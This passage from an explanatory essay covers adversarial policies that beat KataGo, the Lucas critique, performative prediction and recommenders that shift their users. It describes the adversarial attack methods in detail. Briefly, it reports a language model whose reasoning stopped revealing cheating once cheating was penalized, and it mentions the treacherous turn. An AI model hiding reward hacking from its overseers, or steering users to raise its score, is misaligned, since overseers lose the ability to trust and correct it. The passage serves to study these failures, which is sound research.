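A small sample can also hide real differences. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two tuned versions of a system that checks whether evidence supports claims. Both got 16 of 24 tuning examples right, but they differed by about 8 points on 120 new ones. Every prompt, including the original, failed on a shared set of 49 of the new examples, so choosing among these prompts could not have helped with those.

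Testing on new questions from the same source reveals inflated scores but can miss weaknesses that appear on other tasks. Tuned prompts tend to grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that fit the tuning examples. According to *TextReg* (2026), such a prompt may still do well on new questions from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

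In all these cases the searcher wants the system to do well. The clearest experiment with a searcher who wants it to fail used KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The network alone plays like a weak professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that with 512 visits (roughly, positions examined) per move, KataGo is over 600 rating points above the best human, which implies winning about 97 percent of games.

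The researchers trained an adversary, a much smaller network, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not use its internal numbers. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a version that was stronger or searched more.

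The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo's network, playing without search, passed too early while estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. The adversary then passed too and won. It beat the network in 99.9 percent of games after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo. This weakness was arguably a technicality, and a hard-coded rule against early passing made the adversary lose all 1,000 test games.

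The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It found a flaw in KataGo's play itself, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training and under 2 percent as many games.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
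| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but not enough. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary plays badly from the start, and in one typical game KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary leaves a small group of stones that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A person who had played Go for a few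 months might have found the moves that save the ring.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the color of one stone. This broke the ring but changed the score by at most a point and left the best next move the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it played poorly against people. The researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team also beat it. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents, which may have lost it some games, though the researchers doubt that an accurate model of them would have helped much.

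People could copy the strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. The method also worked on another program, Leela Zero, and other players have since used it to beat several more. The adversary itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero.

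### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a variant of the same strategy.

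Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defense.

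| Defended program | Adversary's strategy | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's | Program's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" trick | 6% | 512 visits | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Ring with a small group inside | 26% | 65,536 visits | 42% |
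| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Long ring | 5% | 512 visits | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 467% | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The adversary's total training compute was 467 percent of the transformer's. The percentage is high because the transformer had trained only briefly and most of the adversary's total came from its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 409 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than the 563 days that the transformer's own training took.

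The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Each version of KataGo also learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, usually in more than 95 percent of games. But a repaired program then lost to a variant that would look almost the same to a human player. The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. After nine rounds, it lost 66 percent of its games to the KataGo version it had started from.

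A network without convolutions also failed, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent with its own habits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, an online summary of the work, KataGo's developer argued in more detail that fights over ring-shaped groups take an enormous number of forms but are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. An adversary finds one or two of the many flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and gains little by finding the rest. On this account, even nine rounds of repair would cover only a small part of the problem.

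The gift trick is similar. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. The developer estimates that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions. The same shape often comes up harmlessly in ordinary games, and in the positions where the trick works, the network's predictions don't change when the rule does. One of the newer strategies against KataGo, however, is difficult for humans to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

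*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutions with a transformer, using ring positions from games that KataGo had lost. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### Opponents and ordinary users

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it or studied with it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did. Some of those players were trying to beat the program, just as the adversary was trained to. They could play a fixed opponent repeatedly and adjust, which Wang and colleagues describe as a kind of attack, but they did not play a million games against it. KataGo was therefore superhuman on average for years while having a flaw that a directed search could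 find and ordinary players apparently did not. Once the search had found the flaw, an expert could exploit it after studying the game records, so a flaw that takes a large search to find can still be used by people who could never have run that search.

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favorable case for robustness, because the programs far surpass people on average and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Language models can also fail badly when people craft inputs to defeat their safeguards.

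None of this shows how often systems fail people who want good answers. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so an adversary that selects for wins selects directly for KataGo's mistakes. A user who regenerates a chatbot's answer keeps a mistake only if it looks good to them. A person who hopes to hear that a mole is harmless falls between the two cases, because they aren't trying to make the chatbot fail but are looking for the answer its makers most want it to avoid.

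## The Lucas critique: estimated relationships that fail once policy uses them

The adversaries in the Go experiments played a frozen program, so any flaw they found was still there in the next game. A government that acts on an economic relationship, by contrast, may change it. The relationship was estimated from how people behaved under the old government policy, and they may behave differently under a new one. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

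### A Phillips curve that moves

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists drew similar curves relating price inflation to unemployment, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Suppose that the unemployment rate, in percent, is really

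5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Employers hire more when prices rise faster than they and their workers expected when they agreed on wages. Suppose that for many years people expect 2 percent inflation, and that as the actual rate varies between 1 and 3 percent, unemployment varies between 5.5 and 4.5 percent. The data fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation perfectly. According to that line, 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent.

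A government that tries this gets 3 percent unemployment in the first year, because people still expect 2 percent inflation. Once they expect 6 percent, unemployment returns to 5 percent and inflation stays at 6. Getting back to 3 percent unemployment would then take 10 percent inflation, and then 14 percent once people expected 10. The first year's result seems to confirm the line, but the line stops working once expectations change.

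The government might then return inflation to 3 percent while people still expect 6. Unemployment would be 6.5 percent, although the old data show 4.5 percent at the same inflation rate. The Lucas critique differs from the earlier cases of selection, in which an optimizer reached options that nobody had tested. Here, the old data include many years of 3 percent inflation, but people's expectations have changed since then. The failure also doesn't require any search, because a government that chose 6 percent at random would get the same result.

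As with the tank photos, more data of the same kind could not have revealed the problem, because the data would have to include times when expected inflation differed.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments used in the 1960s and 1970s. In his notation, such a model predicts the next state of the economy as

F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the current state, x contains policy and other outside influences, θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data, and ε is random shocks. To compare two policies, an economist would estimate θ once, insert each policy as a different series of values for x, and see which gave the better result.

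This works only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government follows. But the equations describe households' and firms' choices, many of which depend on their expectations about the future. If a new policy changes what people can reasonably expect, those who forecast sensibly will change their choices, and θ will change too. Lucas suggested writing it as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule.

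His first example is consumer spending. In the theory he uses, people spend a fixed share of their long-run average income, which they estimate from past income. An equation fitted to their behavior will therefore make spending depend on current and past income, with recent years counting most. Suppose people spend 90 percent of their long-run average income, value next year's dollar at 95 cents, and give each year's income 70 percent of the weight of the following year's. The equation then predicts about $300 of extra spending from an extra $1,000 this year, because it was fitted to a past mixture of lasting and temporary income changes.

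If the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year, people who believe the announcement will spend $900 more at once. If it announces a single payment of $1,000, they will spend about $45 more that year. The equation predicts $300 in both cases. An income change of $1,000 is ordinary, and the equation may have predicted spending well for decades. For the permanent supplement, the prediction rises toward $900 over the years, but Lucas shows that the error never disappears if the supplement keeps growing.

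The error can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would increase investment, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to invest during a recession. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for the cost of capital (14 percent) and depreciation (15 percent), Lucas calculated that a credit firms knew would always be short-lived could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. These estimates assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected the true factors to be somewhat smaller.

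His model of the Phillips curve adds another way for the relationship to change. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level, so when their price rises, they must guess how much of the increase is specific to their market. They produce more only in response to that part. If surprises in the general price level and changes in relative prices have equal variance, sellers attribute half of a price surprise to their own market. If government policy makes the variance of general price surprises four times that of relative price changes, they attribute only a fifth to it. Erratic inflation therefore weakens the relationship that a government would want to use, even if average inflation stays the same.

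Economists had tested whether inflation permanently lowers unemployment by simulating lasting inflation in their models, and had usually found that it does. Lucas argued that these tests could not answer the question. Suppose that people in the Phillips example have learned that half of any change in inflation carries over to the next year. An equation that predicts unemployment from this year's and last year's inflation will then have coefficients of −0.5 and +0.25. Their sum suggests that each point of permanent inflation lowers unemployment by a quarter of a point, although the true long-run effect is zero. The coefficient on past inflation reflects how people forecast under the old policy, and they would forecast differently under a policy of permanently higher inflation.

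Lucas called the models' forecasting success unquestioned, but pointed out that forecasters achieved it partly by adjusting the equations whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low. These corrections keep forecasts for the next few months accurate as θ drifts. They don't help predict how θ will change under a policy that nobody has tried, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model is useful for choosing policy.

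Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of some policy changes. If a government adopts a clear rule and people understand it, an economist can work out what they will expect. If the government acts without any announced pattern, people will learn the new policy slowly and irregularly, and nobody can predict their responses with confidence.

### Earlier versions

Lucas wrote that economists before him had anticipated most of his criticism. In the 1930s Ragnar Frisch called a relationship "autonomous" to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the economy. In 1944 his student Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relationship between pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed, but that relationship will fail as soon as the engine or the road changes.

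Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas cites, asked in 1953 when a decision-maker needs to know the underlying structure. In his example, a firm wants to choose the output that maximizes its after-tax profit. If the tax rate has been constant and will stay so, the firm can observe how profit has varied with output. If the rate is about to change, that record reflects the old rate, and the firm has to know how costs, prices and the tax combine to produce profit. Leonid Hurwicz generalized the idea in 1962 by defining a relationship as structural only relative to a set of possible changes, so the same relationship may be structural for one kind of change and not for another.

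Goodhart's 1975 remark about statistical regularities drew on Britain's experience with monetary policy. Economists at the Bank of England, where he was an adviser, had found in 1960s data that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship to their incomes and interest rates. This suggested that the Bank could limit the growth of money by raising interest rates. In 1971 the authorities removed their ceilings on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Over the next two years, the broad measure of money, which includes most bank deposits, grew much faster than the equations predicted. Banks were now free to compete for funds and raised the rates they paid on deposits, so higher interest rates no longer made deposits less attractive.

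Here it was mainly bankers who changed their behavior, because new rules let them. Expectations about future policy matter less than in Lucas's examples. But this case and Lucas's examples both involve people responding to a policy change, unlike most of the modern variants of Goodhart's law described earlier.

### How much it matters in practice

The critique's logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much θ changes for a given change in policy. If people mostly extrapolate from the past, or if the policy change is small, the old equations may remain nearly correct. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, therefore treat the critique as a hypothesis to test separately for each model.

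Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested it on the demand for money in Britain with a test of super exogeneity, which looks for a time when policy clearly changed and checks whether the equation for people's behavior changed as well. If the equation remained stable, the critique did not matter much in that case. They concluded that this test and numerous similar studies refuted the critique for the relationships examined.

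The test can also give this result because it misses real changes. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was true and quantitatively important, and found that the test could not detect it in small samples. Economic samples are usually small, since forty years of quarterly data contain only 160 observations.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also used simulations to measure the size of the effect. He objected that Lindé's model reproduced actual economic fluctuations poorly and that the equations tested were of little current interest. In his own simulated economy, the central bank changed its rule for setting interest rates halfway through 240 quarters. The changes were similar to those that researchers had estimated for the US Federal Reserve around 1980. Households and firms knew the rule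 in force and, in most versions of the model, looked ahead to some degree. He then fitted equations that used only past values and applied the Chow test, a standard check of whether separate equations for the two halves fit much better than one equation for the whole.

The test is set to detect a change in 5 percent of samples where there is none. Across the forward-looking versions, it typically detected a change in 6 percent of samples, and at most in 15.8 percent. The fitted coefficients were also economically similar under the different rules, so the test's weakness only partly explains the low detection rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4 percent. He warned that a model that is stable under past policy changes may still fail under a change outside historical experience.

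Rudebusch's simulations left out an important change, from a weak response to inflation to a strong one. Some estimates suggest that before 1980 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. Rudebusch raised these responses to 1.1 points because his method required a stable economy. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept a weak response of 0.4 points in the first period and raised it to 1.5 in the second. In their simulations, this change alone reduced the standard deviation of inflation by 67 percent.

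They also found a flaw in the usual test, the Chow test, which assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the change. In their simulations, the errors of the output and inflation equations shrank by more than half, which made changes in the coefficients harder to find. The table gives the chance of detecting a real change, using tests that report a false one 5 percent of the time.

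| Equation | Standard test, 143 quarters | Corrected test, 143 quarters | Standard test, 300 quarters | Corrected test, 300 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 3% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 19% | 78% |
| Interest rate (the policy rule) | 91% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

The standard test almost always detects the change in policy but rarely detects the resulting changes in people's behavior. The early studies found this pattern and took it as evidence against the critique. Even the corrected test usually misses the change in the output equation.

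When Lubik and Surico applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no change in the output and inflation equations. The corrected test found changes in the interest rate equation in 1980, the inflation equation in 1981 and the output equation in 1983. The timing fits the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation under Paul Volcker, who became its chairman in 1979. But other causes could have changed the equations, and some economists attribute the calmer economy of those years mainly to smaller shocks. Lubik and Surico reply that smaller shocks would not explain why high inflation also became less persistent. In their model, the policy change cut inflation's persistence by 58 percent, while smaller shocks alone raised it slightly. They acknowledge that their results depend on the model.

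On this evidence, past policy changes probably did alter people's behavior, but often too little to show up in a few decades of data, and simple equations fitted to the past remained useful for modest changes in policy.

### Predicting a new policy

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters, such as people's willingness to delay spending and the technology available to firms, which should not change with policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* had earlier taken a less drastic approach, keeping existing models but making the people in them revise their expectations to suit each policy. Either method can fail if its assumptions about people are wrong. Estrella and Fuhrer found that equations based on forward-looking decisions fitted US data much worse than equations that used only past values, and that some of the forward-looking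 equations seemed less stable when policy changed. Rudebusch also lists several deep-parameter models that had failed stability tests.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023) that economists can sometimes predict the effect of a new policy rule without a full model of the economy. They assume that people care about a rule only through the current and future policy they expect it to produce. A new rule then has the same effect as keeping the old rule and announcing departures from it that lead people to expect the same policy path. An economist who has measured how the economy responds to policy surprises, and to news about policy at each future date, can combine these responses to predict the new rule's effect.

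In the Phillips example, suppose past episodes show that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, while expected inflation leaves it unchanged. An economist who knows this can predict the effect of a lasting rise in inflation from 2 to 6 percent without knowing why people respond as they do. Unemployment will fall from 5 to 3 percent in the first year, then return to 5 percent once people expect the higher inflation.

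The method works only if responses are proportional to the size of the change, which is doubtful for large reforms. In principle, it also requires economists to measure the response to news about every future date, but they have evidence for only a few kinds of announcement. Nor does it cover Lucas's own account of the Phillips curve, in which sellers respond differently because policy has made prices more erratic, even if they expect the same average path.

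### Which conditions carry over to AI

The critique applies most directly when an AI system acts on predictions about people who can respond. A spam filter learns which words spammers use, and the spammers change their words once it starts blocking them. A phrase that once identified spam may then appear mostly in honest email. Spammers don't need to understand the filter, since they can keep trying until a message gets through.

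The Lucas critique doesn't apply when the predicted relationship is a fact of nature. A superconductor's critical temperature stays the same however hard engineers search for a better material. Testing the chosen option then gives a lasting answer, whereas a test of how people respond may be out of date by the time a company relies on it.

An estimated relationship can fail because the AI system itself changes. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning reveals cheating, the reasoning may stop revealing it, as happened in the o3-mini experiments described earlier. This didn't require the model to have expectations about its developers, because training changed its behavior directly. Expectations matter only for a system that can anticipate how people will treat it and act accordingly, as in the treacherous turn. If a model can't do this and its weights are fixed, it will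 respond to a given input the same way as before, whatever its developers plan.

Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict people's responses should tell them what the policy is. This advice works poorly with opponents. A company that published its spam filter's rules might predict spammers' behavior more easily, but it would also tell them how to get through.

AI companies have an advantage over governments because they can try a change on some users and compare them with the rest. This avoids the shortage of data that weakened the economic tests, but a short trial measures how people respond before they have adapted. In a one-year trial of 6 percent inflation, unemployment would have been 3 percent. A trial on one user in ten may also miss changes that happen only when everyone is affected. For example, sellers on a shopping site have little reason to rewrite their listings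 for a ranking system that only a tenth of customers see.

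## Systems whose outputs change the data they meet next

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how often it predicts a reader's next click. Half the readers are football fans, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90 percent of the time. The other half have mixed interests, and it predicts theirs correctly only 50 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is 70 percent. If the recommender fills the front page with football, many of the mixed readers will leave. Once they make up only a tenth of the audience, overall accuracy rises to 86 percent, even though the recommender predicts no individual reader better than before.

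Some mixed readers may stay and come to like football, which raises accuracy further. Both changes are self-induced distribution shift. They can happen without readers knowing that the recommender exists, whereas the people in the Lucas critique respond to what they expect a government to do.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system will exploit such a shift to raise its score. They call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve the score. The incentive is hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed otherwise. The news site's recommender has an incentive to lose its mixed readers because football fans are easier to predict, but that does not settle whether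 training will teach it to do so.

The first test is a prediction problem. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have variance 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second increases its average error on the second by about 0.25 but eliminates its error on the first, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

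Ordinary training passed this test. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and predicting more than 0.5 increases that error. The benefit comes a round later, and the adjustment to the earlier prediction doesn't take it into account.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. This method selects learners by their results, including any benefit from changing the conditions. In large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the measure of error was the same as before. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

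In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it gives up points now to improve later conditions. Simple training again passed, and population-based training often failed.

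One method, Q-learning, failed without any outer layer. It estimates the value of each move from past rewards, and it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves and got credit for the good conditions the earlier moves had created. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had chosen, and the learner always came to defect from the others.

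Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and readers returned more often if they liked the top article. The audience therefore changed under any recommender, and they tested whether population-based training made it change more. With that training, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60 percent. The simulation is too crude to show how large the effect would be on a real site.

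Many companies could add such an outer layer without intending to. A site might test several recommenders on different groups of users for a month each and keep the one with the highest engagement. Even if developers trained each recommender only to predict the next click, the comparison would favor any that had made its users easier to please.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. A learner that improves future conditions then helps whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favors it. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The worst exception was a population of 10 with selection every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. The researchers think it is unsuitable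 there because the audiences become less alike, and the best recommender for one may be wrong for another.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every θ. A model is stable if it has the lowest average error of any model on the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data that would result from its own use.

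Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day its users will watch on average, and offers more videos when the prediction is higher, so that the actual average is 10 + 0.5 × prediction. If the first prediction is 0, people watch 10 minutes. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 10, but people then watch 15 minutes. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20, where the prediction would be correct. The table shows what happens when the response factor, 0.5 here, is different.

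| Response factor | First five predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |

The factor is negative when a prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, as when the navigation app predicts a quiet street and drivers then make it busy. Even with a factor below 1, the prediction can take many retrainings to settle. Starting from 0, it gets within 1 of its final value after 5 retrainings with a factor of 0.5, but after 44 with a factor of 0.9.

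Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can move per unit change in the model's parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β limits how fast the slope of the error measure can change as the parameters or the data change. For the squared error of a single prediction, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the table.

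If the measure of error is a straight line, γ is zero and even the weakest response from the data can prevent convergence. In one of the paper's examples, the model's setting can range from −1 to 1, and the best setting is always at one end, like the corners described earlier. Setting the model to 1 makes the average outcome slightly positive, so the best setting becomes −1. Setting it to −1 makes the average slightly negative, so the best setting becomes 1 again. Retraining swings the model between the two extremes, however weakly the data respond.

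Another of the paper's examples shows how stable and optimal models differ. The example is a biased coin, but its numbers can also describe a bank. Half of the applicants have a good credit record. Before the bank uses a model, 70 percent of these applicants repay, compared with 30 percent of the others. The bank then offers lower interest rates to people it expects to repay, which helps them do so. Repayment rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 percent, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below.

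| Model | Forecast, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, so they are less accurate as probabilities than the stable model's, but they push the two groups further apart, which makes each applicant easier to predict. Applicants with a bad record are worse off. The optimal model gives them a 17 percent chance of repaying, and 23 percent repay, whereas 25 percent repay under the stable model. "Optimal" refers only to the model's error, not to what is good for the applicants.

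Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize that in general a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that finding the optimum is usually much harder, because a developer must know how the data would respond to every possible model. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces.

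### Shift as a side effect and shift as a gain

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed and fits a model to them. Any shift in the data that the model then causes is a side effect, which may make the model better or worse. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model to treat them less aggressively, patients would have suffered and the model's predictions would have become wrong, but developers would at least have seen from the rising error that something had changed.

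When developers compare models by how well each does on the data it has produced, their search for the optimal model favors models that change their users in ways that raise the score. Population-based training makes this comparison automatically. Developers who monitor only the score will see an improvement but miss the change in users. To find it, they have to measure the users, for example by comparing them with similar people who never used the system.

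Sometimes a system's owner knows from the start that it can gain by influencing people's behavior. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes "performative power", a firm's ability to use predictions to steer people toward outcomes more profitable for the firm. If the firm chooses its model for this purpose, the incentive is not hidden.

Causing a shift can also be a system's legitimate purpose. A collision warning works if the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, and each student who graduates because of that help makes a prediction look wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure of such systems, because their predictions would score better if nobody acted on them.

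### Evidence from recommenders

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos reminding people to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent, and eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9 percent higher than in the comparison group, and the share about books was 2.4 percent lower.

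Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them. It therefore had little data about those users' interest until the campaign supplied some, and then its recommendations changed. This is another way a system's record can mislead, since the data mainly cover what the system has already shown.

Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign caused lasting changes in use and recommendations, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers inferred the learning from the pattern of results, and they can't fully exclude the possibility that the celebrity videos acted as advertising for the platform. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so part of the change may have come from people staying up later and seeing different videos, without any retraining.

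Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a feed can change which accounts its users follow. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among previous users of the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no significant difference, which suggests that they keep following accounts the algorithm led them to.

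Follows affect what people see later, so an algorithm that changes whom people follow can influence even a feed that doesn't use it. But the follow data for people who began on the chronological feed cover only 556 users, and the true difference could plausibly be from 0.5 to 7 points. The experiment also did not measure whether the new follows changed the algorithm's later training.

### Evidence from language models

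Developers train language models largely on web pages, many of which now contain text from earlier models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5.1 million pages and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. It estimates that about 24 percent of the pages web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites ranked highest by their links from other sites and 27.5 percent on those ranked lowest. This is good evidence that the source of training data is changing, but it doesn't show that later models are worse.

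Most of the evidence of harm comes from the laboratory. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models repeatedly trained on their own output gradually lost quality and diversity. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained five generations of models on medical reports, and each generation after the first learned only from reports the previous one had written.

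Real training data still include a lot of human writing, which limits how far a model's habits build up over generations. Suppose each generation uses a certain word once more per 10,000 words than the text it learned from. If each generation learns only from the previous one, the excess grows to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If 24 percent of the training text comes from the previous generation and the rest is unaffected, the excess settles at about 1.3. With 90 percent, it would settle at 10. The calculation is the same as for the video site, with the share from the previous generation as the response factor.

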